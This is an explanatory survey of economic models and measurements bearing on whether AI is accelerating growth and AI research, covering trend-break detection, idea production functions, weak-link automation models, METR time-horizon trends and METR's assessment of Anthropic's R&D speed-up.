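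Even a well-understood process can be hard to forecast from its early growth. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted an epidemic model to Spain's COVID-19 data. They could not tell from a slowdown in new infections when infections would peak, or whether the measures in force were strong enough to make them fall. They concluded that forecasters can give probabilities for different outcomes but can't calculate the turning point with certainty in advance.

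### How economists recognised two shifts in US productivity

Output per hour worked in American businesses outside farming grew by almost 3% a year from 1948 to 1973, by 1.5% until 1995, and then by about 3% again for roughly a decade. Kahn and Rich's *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* explains that these changes were hard to see at the time because quarterly growth rates have a standard deviation of almost 4 percentage points. With that much noise, a shift of 1.5 points takes about 27 quarters, or nearly seven years, to reach two standard errors.

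The 1973 slowdown went unrecognised for many years. Many economists think this made inflation worse, because policymakers overestimated how much the economy could produce and set interest rates too low.

The pickup of the mid-1990s was easier to notice but hard to interpret. The economist Robert Gordon attributed about half of it to a temporary boom and much of the rest to the computer industry itself, but Kevin Stiroh found that the pickup had spread to industries that bought computers. Economists still disagreed when Nordhaus (2002) tried to settle the question with new data on individual industries. According to Kahn and Rich, it took the recession of 2001, when productivity kept growing fairly strongly, to convince most economists that faster growth was likely to last. That was about five years after the pickup began.

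Kahn and Rich thought a better method could have cut the delay. In *Tracking the New Economy* (2003), they argued that faster productivity growth should eventually raise hourly pay and consumer spending at the same rate, so all three series should share a trend. Their model assumes that this trend is in either a high-growth or low-growth state, and estimates the probability of each. It also uses hours worked to filter out booms and recessions. With data up to the end of 1998, the model gave a 69% probability that the economy was in the high-growth state. A year later, the probability was above 95%. When the model used only productivity and hours worked, the probability was still about 50% in 2002.

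The extra series also produced false alarms. The estimated probability of high growth reached 72% in 1977, 82% in 1986 and 67% in 1992, all during the long slow period. Counting the real shift, there were at least four alarms and only one was correct, a share close to the 30% calculated above.

This first test was also easier than a real forecast, because it used revised figures and a model fitted to the whole period. When Kahn and Rich later repeated it with the data available each August from 1993, the model again detected the pickup within two years. But they had designed the model after the pickup, and the new test started too late to include the false alarms of 1977 and 1986.

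In 2005 the model began to signal a return to slow growth. After statisticians revised the pay figures upward, the estimated probability of slow growth fell below 5%, and Kahn and Rich called the episode a "false alarm". Economists have since dated a new productivity slowdown to about that time, so the original signal was probably right. That dating also means the pickup of the 1990s lasted only about ten years.

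Even twelve years of data after 1995 left doubt about whether productivity growth had sped up. Elliott and Müller (2008), in *Pre and Post Break Parameter Inference*, examined productivity growth since 1973 and found a rise of 1.1 percentage points at the end of 1995. Given their noise estimates, that is almost exactly two standard errors. It would narrowly pass a test if the date had been chosen in advance, but it is well short of the 2.9 standard errors needed after searching the data for a date. A stability test that did not assume a date could not rule out constant growth, even at the lenient 10% level.

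### What shortens the wait

Several series that speed up together are more informative than one. If four independent series each vary by 2 points a year and all rise from 2% to 3%, the rise in their average reaches two standard errors in 4 years, compared with 16 for a single series. *Testing For and Dating Common Breaks in Multivariate Time Series* (Bai, Lumsdaine and Stock, 1998) shows that adding series with the same break also narrows the uncertainty about its date, which lengthening the record doesn't do. According to *Common breaks in means and in variances for panel data* (2010), a researcher with enough series can identify a new regime from a single observation of each.

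Groen and colleagues monitored British inflation across about 80 categories of prices together. This flagged a possible break in 2005 that tests on the overall index would have missed. They did not consider the evidence overwhelming, and warned that breaks in different categories can cancel out and leave the total unchanged.

The gain also depends on how independent the series are. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the wait is 10 years with four series and at least 8 years with any number. Independence matters for alarms too. In the earlier example, two independent alarms would raise the probability of a real acceleration from 5% to 77%, but the second alarm adds little evidence if both tests are reacting to the same boom.

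Leading indicators help if they respond early without too much noise. Pay and consumption worked for Kahn and Rich because they reflect lasting changes in productivity more than quarterly swings. Adding share prices mostly made the model's estimates more erratic, even in hindsight, although investors try to anticipate growth. Early indicators can also mislead, as the revised pay figures of 2005 showed.

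A break test can't detect an acceleration before it starts, so a forecaster has to rely on base rates or on knowledge of what drives growth. For forecasters without that knowledge, Astral Codex Ten suggests Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a trend will typically last about as long again as it already has. In its usual mathematical form, a trend that has lasted t years has a chance of s/(t + s) of ending within the next s years. Growth in the United States has been steady for 150 years, which gives a 6% chance of a change within a decade, and that change could be a slowdown.

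Knowing the mechanism can improve on this. Engineers who understand an engine, for example, can estimate its top speed. Evidence for a mechanism also makes an alarm more credible. If that evidence raises the probability of an acceleration from 5% to 25% before the test, the same alarm then raises the probability to 73% instead of 30%.

The mechanism still has to be large enough to move the total. In 1997, believers in a "new economy" could point to computers as the mechanism, and they recognised the pickup before the productivity figures could confirm it. Computers kept improving after 2005, but productivity growth slowed.

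## Economic models: what would speed growth up and what would hold it back

Economic models estimate how strong the effect of a technology such as computers or AI has to be to raise growth permanently. In most of them, better technology can speed up the research that improves it further, but tasks that technology has not reached can hold back the rest of the economy.

### Research that feeds on itself

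Economists describe research with an idea production function:

dA/dt = A^φ × R^λ

Here A is the level of technology and R is research effort. Erdil and Besiroglu use the same equation for national growth, except that their φ equals 1 − φ in this notation. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, and at lower values researchers partly duplicate one another's work. If φ is below 1, constant research effort produces ever smaller percentage gains.

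Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and that AI which is twice as good does twice as much research. R then grows in step with A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = A^(φ+λ)

This is the hyperbolic equation with b = φ + λ − 1. Growth accelerates if b is above zero, which is the same as

r = λ/(1−φ) > 1

r is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. When r is above 1, each doubling of technology takes less time than the one before. The table shows the effect when λ = 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

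| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 1.19 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Time for ten doublings, a thousandfold gain | 25 years | 10 years | 6.3 years |
| Length of the eleventh doubling | 5.7 years | 1 year | 4 months |

Early on, the three paths are hard to tell apart, because the second doubling takes between 11 and 14 months in all of them. At r = 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about nine years. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this is harder to achieve than such equations suggest, because an improvement can't feed back into research until someone has built the next system with it. Growth can become infinite at a finite date only if the time each of these cycles takes rapidly approaches zero. Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but stays finite at every date.

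### Ideas get harder to find

For the economy as a whole, r seems to be far below 1. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared growth with research effort and found that research productivity was falling sharply everywhere they looked. In the United States it halves every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort over the same period to keep growth constant.

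The 0.32 that Erdil and Besiroglu took from this work is the value of r for the US economy. If research with that r depended only on its own output, progress would soon slow almost to a stop. With λ = 1 and a first doubling that took one year, the second would take more than four years and the third about 19.

A field can improve quickly even if its r is low, as long as its research effort keeps growing. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) makes this point with a "reproduction number" like the one epidemiologists use for infections. It compares how strongly AI feeds back into AI research with how quickly further progress gets harder. Small improvements compound from one generation of AI to the next if the number is above 1, and their effects fade if it is below 1. In the simplest version of the model, making researchers more productive speeds up progress without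 changing this number, so rapid progress in AI is not evidence that this feedback sustains itself.

### How one slow task limits the rest

Economists measure bottlenecks with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which shows how easily more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential. Take two equally weighted tasks with σ = 0.5. Total output is then

Y = 1 / (0.5/X₁ + 0.5/X₂)

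where X₁ and X₂ are the amounts of each task. If both start at 1, output is 1. Making the first task ten times as productive raises output to 1.8, and making it infinitely productive raises output only to 2, because the second task has not improved.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give the general formula. If tasks that account for a share s of all costs become infinitely productive, output is multiplied by

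(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The table applies it to four cases. Software makes up about 2% of US GDP. Jones and Tonetti use half of all pay, or one third of GDP, to represent all the cognitive work that people could do remotely on a computer.

| Share of costs that becomes infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.03 times |
| One third | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 1.9 times |
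| One half | 1.3 times | 2 times | 3.0 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 108 times |

All of these are level jumps, but a large one could still look like a hockey stick for decades. A 20-fold gain spread over 30 years, for example, would add about 10 percentage points to annual growth.

The value of σ matters a lot once machines do most of the work, and economists disagree about it. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, while the research group Epoch AI uses 0.61 in GATE, its model of AI and the economy. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that GATE produced surges in growth more easily than expected, and the higher σ is probably part of the reason. Jones and Tonetti also cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity between capital and labour. This is compatible with their lower σ because firms can also move a task from people to machines, which makes capital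 and labour easier to substitute for each other than the tasks themselves.

### Jones and Tonetti's two futures

In Jones and Tonetti's model, either people or machines can do each task, and firms switch to machines once they become cheaper. To find out how fast this has happened, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in several industries and judge when each was automated. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

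Machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. But each task that machines took over became cheap and stopped limiting output, so output depended more on the tasks people still did. This helps explain how so much automation could coincide with steady growth. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the model implies that later productivity growth would have been at least 87% lower, even if existing machines had kept improving.

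These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If the true pace of automation was half what those answers imply, the minimum advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

Jones and Tonetti then let automation speed up research as well as production, with λ = 1 and φ = −2. That makes r one third, in line with Bloom and colleagues. They simulate two futures. In the first, machines keep improving as they have across private business. In the second, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry.

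| | Like private business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain of machines over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | Almost 10% in 2040 |
| Effect by 2060 | Incomes 13% above the old trend | Incomes infinite, unless some tasks always need people |

Growth in the very long run depends on the last few tasks. If machines eventually take over every task, growth explodes. If 3% of tasks always require people, growth ends up near 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. In the private business version of the model, growth figures for the next 75 years would not be enough to distinguish these two futures.

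The slow version is closer to an explosion than its modest numbers suggest. Jones and Tonetti summarise the total feedback in a number, Φ, and growth explodes if it is above 1. It is 0.95 in the private business version and 2.06 in the computer version. Even at 0.95, growth eventually approaches 19% a year, but over such a long time that nobody alive today would see it. They also give a rough formula for Φ in terms of current data:

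Φ ≈ (people's own improvement + automation rate/(1−σ)) / economic growth

For private business, this equals (0.5% + 1.7%/0.7)/3%, or about 1. If σ were 0.5 instead of 0.3, it would be 1.3. So the model is better evidence that an acceleration would be slow than that it would never become explosive.

The computer version also starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual rate in the United States. Jones and Tonetti treat the two versions as extremes and expect the real economy to combine them, but so far it looks like the slow version.

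### What the weak-link model leaves out

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, responded to an earlier version of the model. Coey accepts it as a way of measuring past automation but doubts that it will change the minds of people who expect AI to be different, for five reasons:

- New ideas improve all tasks according to a fixed pattern, while real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks.
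- The model does not separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so AI research cannot accelerate by itself.
- The parameters come from decades of data and stay fixed, although AI might help scientists build on earlier work (a higher φ) and use their effort better (a higher λ).
- There is no separate stock of digital workers that investment could expand.
- People and machines never do a task together, so better machines don't make people more productive at the tasks that hold output back.

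The third objection could change the result most. If AI raised φ from −2 to −1, r would rise from one third to one half and Φ from 0.95 to about 1.4. Growth would then eventually explode, even though ideas would still be getting harder to find. Coey acknowledges having only anecdotes that AI is having this effect.

The objection about digital workers is weaker than it looks, because machines in the model already replace people completely at any task they take over, and investment can multiply them. The tasks that machines can't yet do are what limit growth. Companies have also long had good reason to aim research at automating expensive human tasks, so the historical automation rate already includes some of that effort, though AI could make such research more successful.

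### Moll and Imas on double-digit growth

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas expect AI's capabilities to expand rapidly but doubt that growth will follow. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) responds to forecasts such as the 10 to 15% a year suggested by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They recommend first estimating how much richer a country will be in 15 years, and then working out the growth rate.

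| Annual growth | Income after 15 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 100 times |

Growth is also unlikely to speed up suddenly. A country that grew by 2% a year for five years would need to grow by about 6% a year over the next ten to double its income by year 15.

This is a good check on careless forecasts, but a large number alone isn't evidence against one. Incomes in today's rich countries rose about fourteenfold between 1870 and 2003, which might have sounded just as implausible in 1870.

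Moll and Imas agree that nothing in standard growth theory rules out double-digit growth. But they argue that it would require five assumptions to hold at once, which probably won't happen.

The first is fast automation across the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines take over about 2% of the remaining human tasks each year, and just over 4% in the fastest industry. At 4% a year, half of today's human tasks would still be left after 17 years. There is little sign yet of a faster pace outside the technology industry. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years.

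Second, people must keep spending heavily on whatever AI makes cheap. A sector's contribution to growth is roughly its share of spending multiplied by its own growth rate. If AI services made up 10% of spending and doubled every year, they would add 10 percentage points to growth, but only 2 points if falling prices cut their share to 2%. Quiggin (2026), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, notes that computing has become vastly cheaper over several decades while its share of the economy has stayed roughly constant. Quiggin thinks AI is slightly more likely to transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, than to take over the economy, but says no one can tell for sure.

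The third assumption is that buyers exist for the output and that firms invest to produce it. The fourth, that AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value, is easier to satisfy. An attack that wiped out 5% of output would cut growth from 15% to about 9% that year, but such attacks would have to keep happening to hold growth down for good.

The fifth assumption is that AI automates research and so causes technology itself to grow explosively. This is the loop described by r.

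The five conditions aren't independent, because AI that could automate research would probably also speed up automation elsewhere and make investment more attractive. The conclusion may therefore be more likely than a list of five conditions makes it sound. If the conditions were independent and each had an 80% chance of holding, all five would hold only 33% of the time.

Moll and Imas consider annual growth of 4 to 5% a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, though they don't call it a forecast. That would still be a hockey stick, since the United States has not had a lasting acceleration of that size since at least 1870. They have also bet that US GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. This is a safer claim than their argument, because they would win the bet even if growth reached 12%.

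### The one input that output cannot buy

Erdil and Besiroglu had already made the case for explosive growth in 2023. They argue that growth is slow today because an economy can use its output to buy more machines but not more people. If capital accounts for a third of output, doubling the number of machines with the same workforce raises output by only 26%. Once machines can do the work of people, doubling the machines doubles output.

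Research adds to this effect. Let a be the share of output that comes from inputs the economy can produce more of. If a constant part of output pays for research and another part for new machines, combining the standard production equation with the idea production function shows that growth accelerates when

r + a > 1

With people doing most of the work, a is about 0.4. Adding 0.32 for r gives 0.72, which is too low for growth to take off. If AI replaced labour and only land and similar resources remained fixed, a might be 0.95. The sum would then be 1.27, which is high enough for growth to take off even if ideas stayed as hard to find as they are now. By this calculation, Moll and Imas's fifth assumption is stronger than necessary, because research needs to respond only a little to extra output if the economy can also produce its own workers.

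The inequality doesn't tell us how soon growth becomes explosive. Ignoring new technology, an economy run entirely by machines grows at

investment share × yearly output per dollar of capital − depreciation

Jones and Tonetti's figures are investment of 20% of income, 40 cents of annual output per dollar of capital, and 5% annual depreciation, which together give growth of only 3% a year. To grow 20% a year with the same investment share, the economy would have to produce $1.25 of output a year per dollar of capital. A $40,000 machine, for example, would have to do $50,000 worth of work a year, and its work would have to stay that valuable as more such machines were built. Or the economy could keep today's output per dollar of capital and invest over 60% of its income.

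Erdil and Besiroglu find that the prediction of explosive growth holds under realistic parameter values, with or without increasing returns to scale, and even if investment takes time. But if σ is below 1 and some tasks always need people, a does not approach 1. In Jones and Tonetti's version with permanent weak links, capital's share of income falls to zero because machine work becomes so cheap.

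Both sides use similar equations but disagree about whether and how soon the last human tasks will disappear. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that could last for decades include rewiring an old building and comforting a patient with dementia at night, neither of which AI can do without capable robots.

### Estimates of the loop inside AI research

AI research could accelerate long before the whole economy does, since it involves fewer kinds of tasks. Its r also appears to be higher. To estimate r, researchers divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at the institute GovAI, compares the published figures with a new one in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*:

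| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Language models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models, earlier estimate | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Several fields | None given | 1–4 |

All the central estimates are well above the 0.32 for the US economy, but most of the ranges include values on both sides of 1.

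Tadepalli thinks a single r is inadequate because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore has two conditions. Efficiency must grow fast enough for the same computers to run more and more automated researchers, and AI must take over the remaining human tasks fast enough to keep them from becoming a bottleneck. Each condition has its own version of r, and both must exceed 1.

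The central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for taking over tasks. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns that the 49% figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on input ranges chosen to span the published evidence.

The 3.45 figure depends on Tadepalli's bold assumption that AI can do all research tasks up to its time horizon and none beyond it. The nonprofit METR measures this horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes half the time. Under this assumption and with the central inputs, software progress alone would automate about two-thirds of the remaining human work in AI research every year, compared with just over 4% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest industry. If test tasks are neater than real research, as critics argue, the true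 rate for AI research could be much lower than Tadepalli's.

Cunningham and colleagues instead estimate how strong the loop is today. They multiply r by two other numbers: the percentage by which research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and how much capability rises when software becomes more efficient. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. If r is 1 and the effect of software efficiency on capability is 6.5, as they estimate, the loop sustains itself if one more ECI point raises research productivity by about 15%.

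Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% per ECI point. Engineers at Anthropic reported that AI had made them four times as productive, and the company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when AI had no clear benefit. Spreading the fourfold gain evenly over those points gives the 9% figure. At 9%, the loop has a little under 60% of the required strength, and the researchers think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

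In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) concludes that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam's chart of the loop's strength links to Cunningham and colleagues' model, and a lower productivity figure explains most of the difference. In a METR survey, technical workers reported that AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. With that range, the formula gives a loop about 3.5 to 7 times too weak to sustain itself.

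The average can also hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last 8 of the 16 points, each of those points would have been worth about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit per point is probably rising. In a METR note (2026), two of the paper's authors call the effect of AI capabilities on the pace of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link in the model, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

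### Which inputs drive the disagreement

Some of these estimates cover different stages of automation. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives a 60% chance that progress would speed up after AI had fully automated AI research. Cunningham and colleagues measure a loop in which people still do much of the work. Both could be right, since the loop could be too weak to speed up progress now but become strong enough once AI does all the research.

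The growth rate of software efficiency matters most among the measured inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that efficiency multiplies by between 1.5 and 10 each year, and they use 3 in their calculation. If they used 10 and kept the same growth in research effort, r would be 2.1 and the required gain would fall from 15% to about 7% per ECI point, which is less than their rough estimate of the actual gain. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the growth rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Both conditions held in 85% of the draws where efficiency growth was in the fastest fifth and in none where it was in the slowest fifth. Knowing σ would remove only 2% of the uncertainty, because human tasks were rarely the tighter limit.

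That last result depends on leaving out another bottleneck, the computing power needed to test ideas with experiments. Tadepalli's model counts only the computing power that runs the automated researchers. According to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, only 10% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments. If experiments and ideas are poor substitutes, additional AI researchers would soon be waiting for computing power to run their experiments.

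Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to try to estimate how easily research labor can substitute for computing power. Two reasonable versions of their model gave conflicting results. Tadepalli describes estimates of this elasticity as ranging from perfect complements, which would stop AI from continually speeding up its own development, to substitutes, which would not. Some software improvements may also work only on larger computers, in which case past efficiency gains overstate what AI could achieve with a fixed stock of chips.

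But the stock of chips can grow. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026) model an economy in which AI raises output and the extra output pays for more computing power. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues present, growth accelerates if the strengths of the research loop and the spending loops add up to more than 1. They roughly estimate the research loop's strength today at 0.56, so the spending loops would have to contribute more than 0.44. The spending loops are slower, because someone has to earn the money and build the data centres.

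Even a loop that passed the threshold would eventually run into limits. Forethought estimates that, after full automation, software could become between a million and 10 quadrillion times more efficient before reaching those limits. Gains of that size would take 6 to 16 years at the recent pace of AI training. Even if they all came within a year or two, a permanent rise in economic growth would still depend on how many tasks needed people.

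## Measurements of AI progress: has the rate risen?

Researchers have looked for an acceleration in the abilities of AI models, the discoveries people make with them, and the productivity of the whole economy. The models' abilities have improved faster since 2024, at least in programming and mathematics. Discoveries have sped up in only some fields, and AI has had little effect on productivity so far.

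### Which curve best predicts the next models

Scores on a single test are a poor guide to the rate of progress, because they can't go above 100%. Researchers therefore combine many tests of different difficulty into one scale. The usual method, item response theory, gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b. The chance of a correct answer is then

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. On this scale, equal gains in ability multiply the odds of success by equal amounts. If a gain of ten points takes a model from a 20% chance on some question to 50%, the next ten points take it to 80%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a scale of this kind. Steady progress appears as a straight line, and an acceleration as an upward bend.

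Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for such a bend in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML V2, in which models get five attempts to submit working code. The researchers fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the early data and used each to predict the scores of later models. They repeated this after adding each new model to the data, then selected the curve with the smallest average error over the following six months. This is a harder test than fitting all the data at once, which nearly always favors more flexible curves.

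Three of the four measures had accelerated. Across those three, the best predictions came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and another to all other models. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

In a table from Epoch AI, the top score among models without reasoning rose from 130.0 in June 2024 to 135.8 in early February 2025, or about 9 points a year. GPT-5, a reasoning model released in August 2025, scores 150. That is a rise of almost 18 points a year since June 2024, though part of it comes from the initial jump to reasoning models.

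Progress on the fourth measure, WeirdML, had not accelerated. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers have not trained their models for its unusual restrictions, but it also has WeirdML scores for only about a year before reasoning models, too short a period to detect a change reliably. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, which are easy to train on because a computer can check the answers. Progress in other subjects may have been slower.

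On any one measure, several curves that keep bending upward predicted about as well as the two straight lines, so a single change of pace in 2024 would look much the same in these data as an acceleration that is still continuing. The two-line model also relies on hindsight, because a forecaster in mid-2024 would not have known to draw a second line.

### Doubling times before and after 2024

The time horizon uses a more familiar unit, the time a task takes a person. METR timed software professionals on most of its 228 tasks, relied on expert estimates for the rest, and ran AI systems on the same tasks. For each system it fitted the equation

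log(p/(1−p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes. The horizon is the length at which p is one half, so log₂ t = α/β. For GPT-4, released in 2023, it is about four minutes.

METR originally found that the time horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, or 3.3-fold growth a year. In its 2026 update, the doubling time for models released since 2024 was about four months, or eightfold growth a year. Doublings therefore came 1.75 times as often. The time horizon is one of Epoch AI's four measures, so METR's finding doesn't independently confirm Epoch AI's result.

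The scale has since run out of tasks long enough to measure the newest models. METR's public chart ends with Anthropic's Claude Mythos in May 2026, and Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes that model as off the scale. In November, METR's latest assessment of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

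### An S-curve, a flat stretch and uncertain human times

An S-curve can fit the same data. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted one to the 15 models that had set records by November 2025. They estimated that the midpoint, after which growth slows in absolute terms, was 6 June 2025. They also modelled ability as the product of two parts, the base model and reasoning, each with its own S-curve. The estimated midpoints were November 2024 for the base model and June 2026 for reasoning.

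There is a proof that a series of technologies that each level off can together produce growth that looks exponential, as long as a new one arrives when the last is fading. The exponential trend in time horizons could therefore depend on further breakthroughs as large as reasoning, which nobody can guarantee.

The S-curve levelled off too soon, as fitted S-curves often do. Its midpoint was June 2025, and an S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the midpoint, so it implied that horizons would never exceed twice their fitted level for that month. Less than a year later, Claude Mythos's horizon was beyond the range METR could measure. Ge and colleagues had fitted the curve to only 15 points, without testing it on later models. They had also measured errors in minutes instead of percentages, which gives the few longest horizons most of the weight. They presented the curve to show how fragile such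 forecasts are, and still considered continued exponential growth plausible.

A doubling of the time horizon also may not always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They found that among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

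Crossing the flat stretch may explain some of the apparent speed-up around 2024. GPT-4's four-minute horizon was inside that stretch, so its successors could gain several doublings with a modest improvement in ability. This can't explain fast doublings above 30 minutes, where difficulty again rises steadily with the logarithm of time. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend.

The human times are uncertain too. METR typically had about four attempts per task, and used expert judgement for the 29% of tasks without a valid measurement. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Multiplying all the human times by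 the same number shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would make the slope wrong.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Public scores cover only the models that companies release. Associated Press reporters Chan and Huamani (2026) write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. METR's staff worked there for eleven weeks from August to October 2026 and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

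The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the method, describes it as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. METR compared the slope of Anthropic's best scores before and after October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the results:

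| Estimate | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main AECI estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be a surprise |

At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two. At 1.1 times, progress would have hardly sped up, so the conclusion depends on how the analyst draws the trend lines. The confidence interval may also be too narrow if METR chose October 2025 because scores rose faster afterwards.

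METR's judgement covers only "well-specified tasks", where success is clearly defined. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training doesn't explain the change. METR guesses that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI, but it calls this split substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the contributions add up, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and the pace without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old one.

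*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers speed up. METR could publish its broad conclusions and disclose the redactions, but it wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The assessment is therefore stronger evidence than a company's own claim but weaker than a study that others can repeat.

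Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. In a document published in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company gave a central estimate just under 2 in the private version and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the document. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

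### A step, a late start or AI helping itself

The AECI scores could show a one-time jump instead of a lasting rise in the pace of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that, looking only at public models, one could argue that Claude Mythos was a single large step and the pace was otherwise unchanged. Mowshowitz thinks the scores of unreleased models rule this out. But when dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart, a mixture of the two also fit the data quite well, with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. dprkay also suspects that two of the unreleased models share their initial training with models that Anthropic did release, in which case they would add less information than two separate models.

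Another explanation is that large-scale training in reasoning may have reached Anthropic a year after OpenAI, as the blogger nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The ECI's acceleration in 2024 came almost entirely from OpenAI, whose pace roughly doubled when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's pace did not change then, but roughly doubled in late 2025. If AI's help had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the best models overall should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, but each company's pace has roughly doubled only once.

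The figure of 1.4 for all developers fits this explanation, because the industry as a whole had already sped up before October 2025. METR offers two other possible reasons for the gap: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less specialised in passing benchmarks than its rivals' models.

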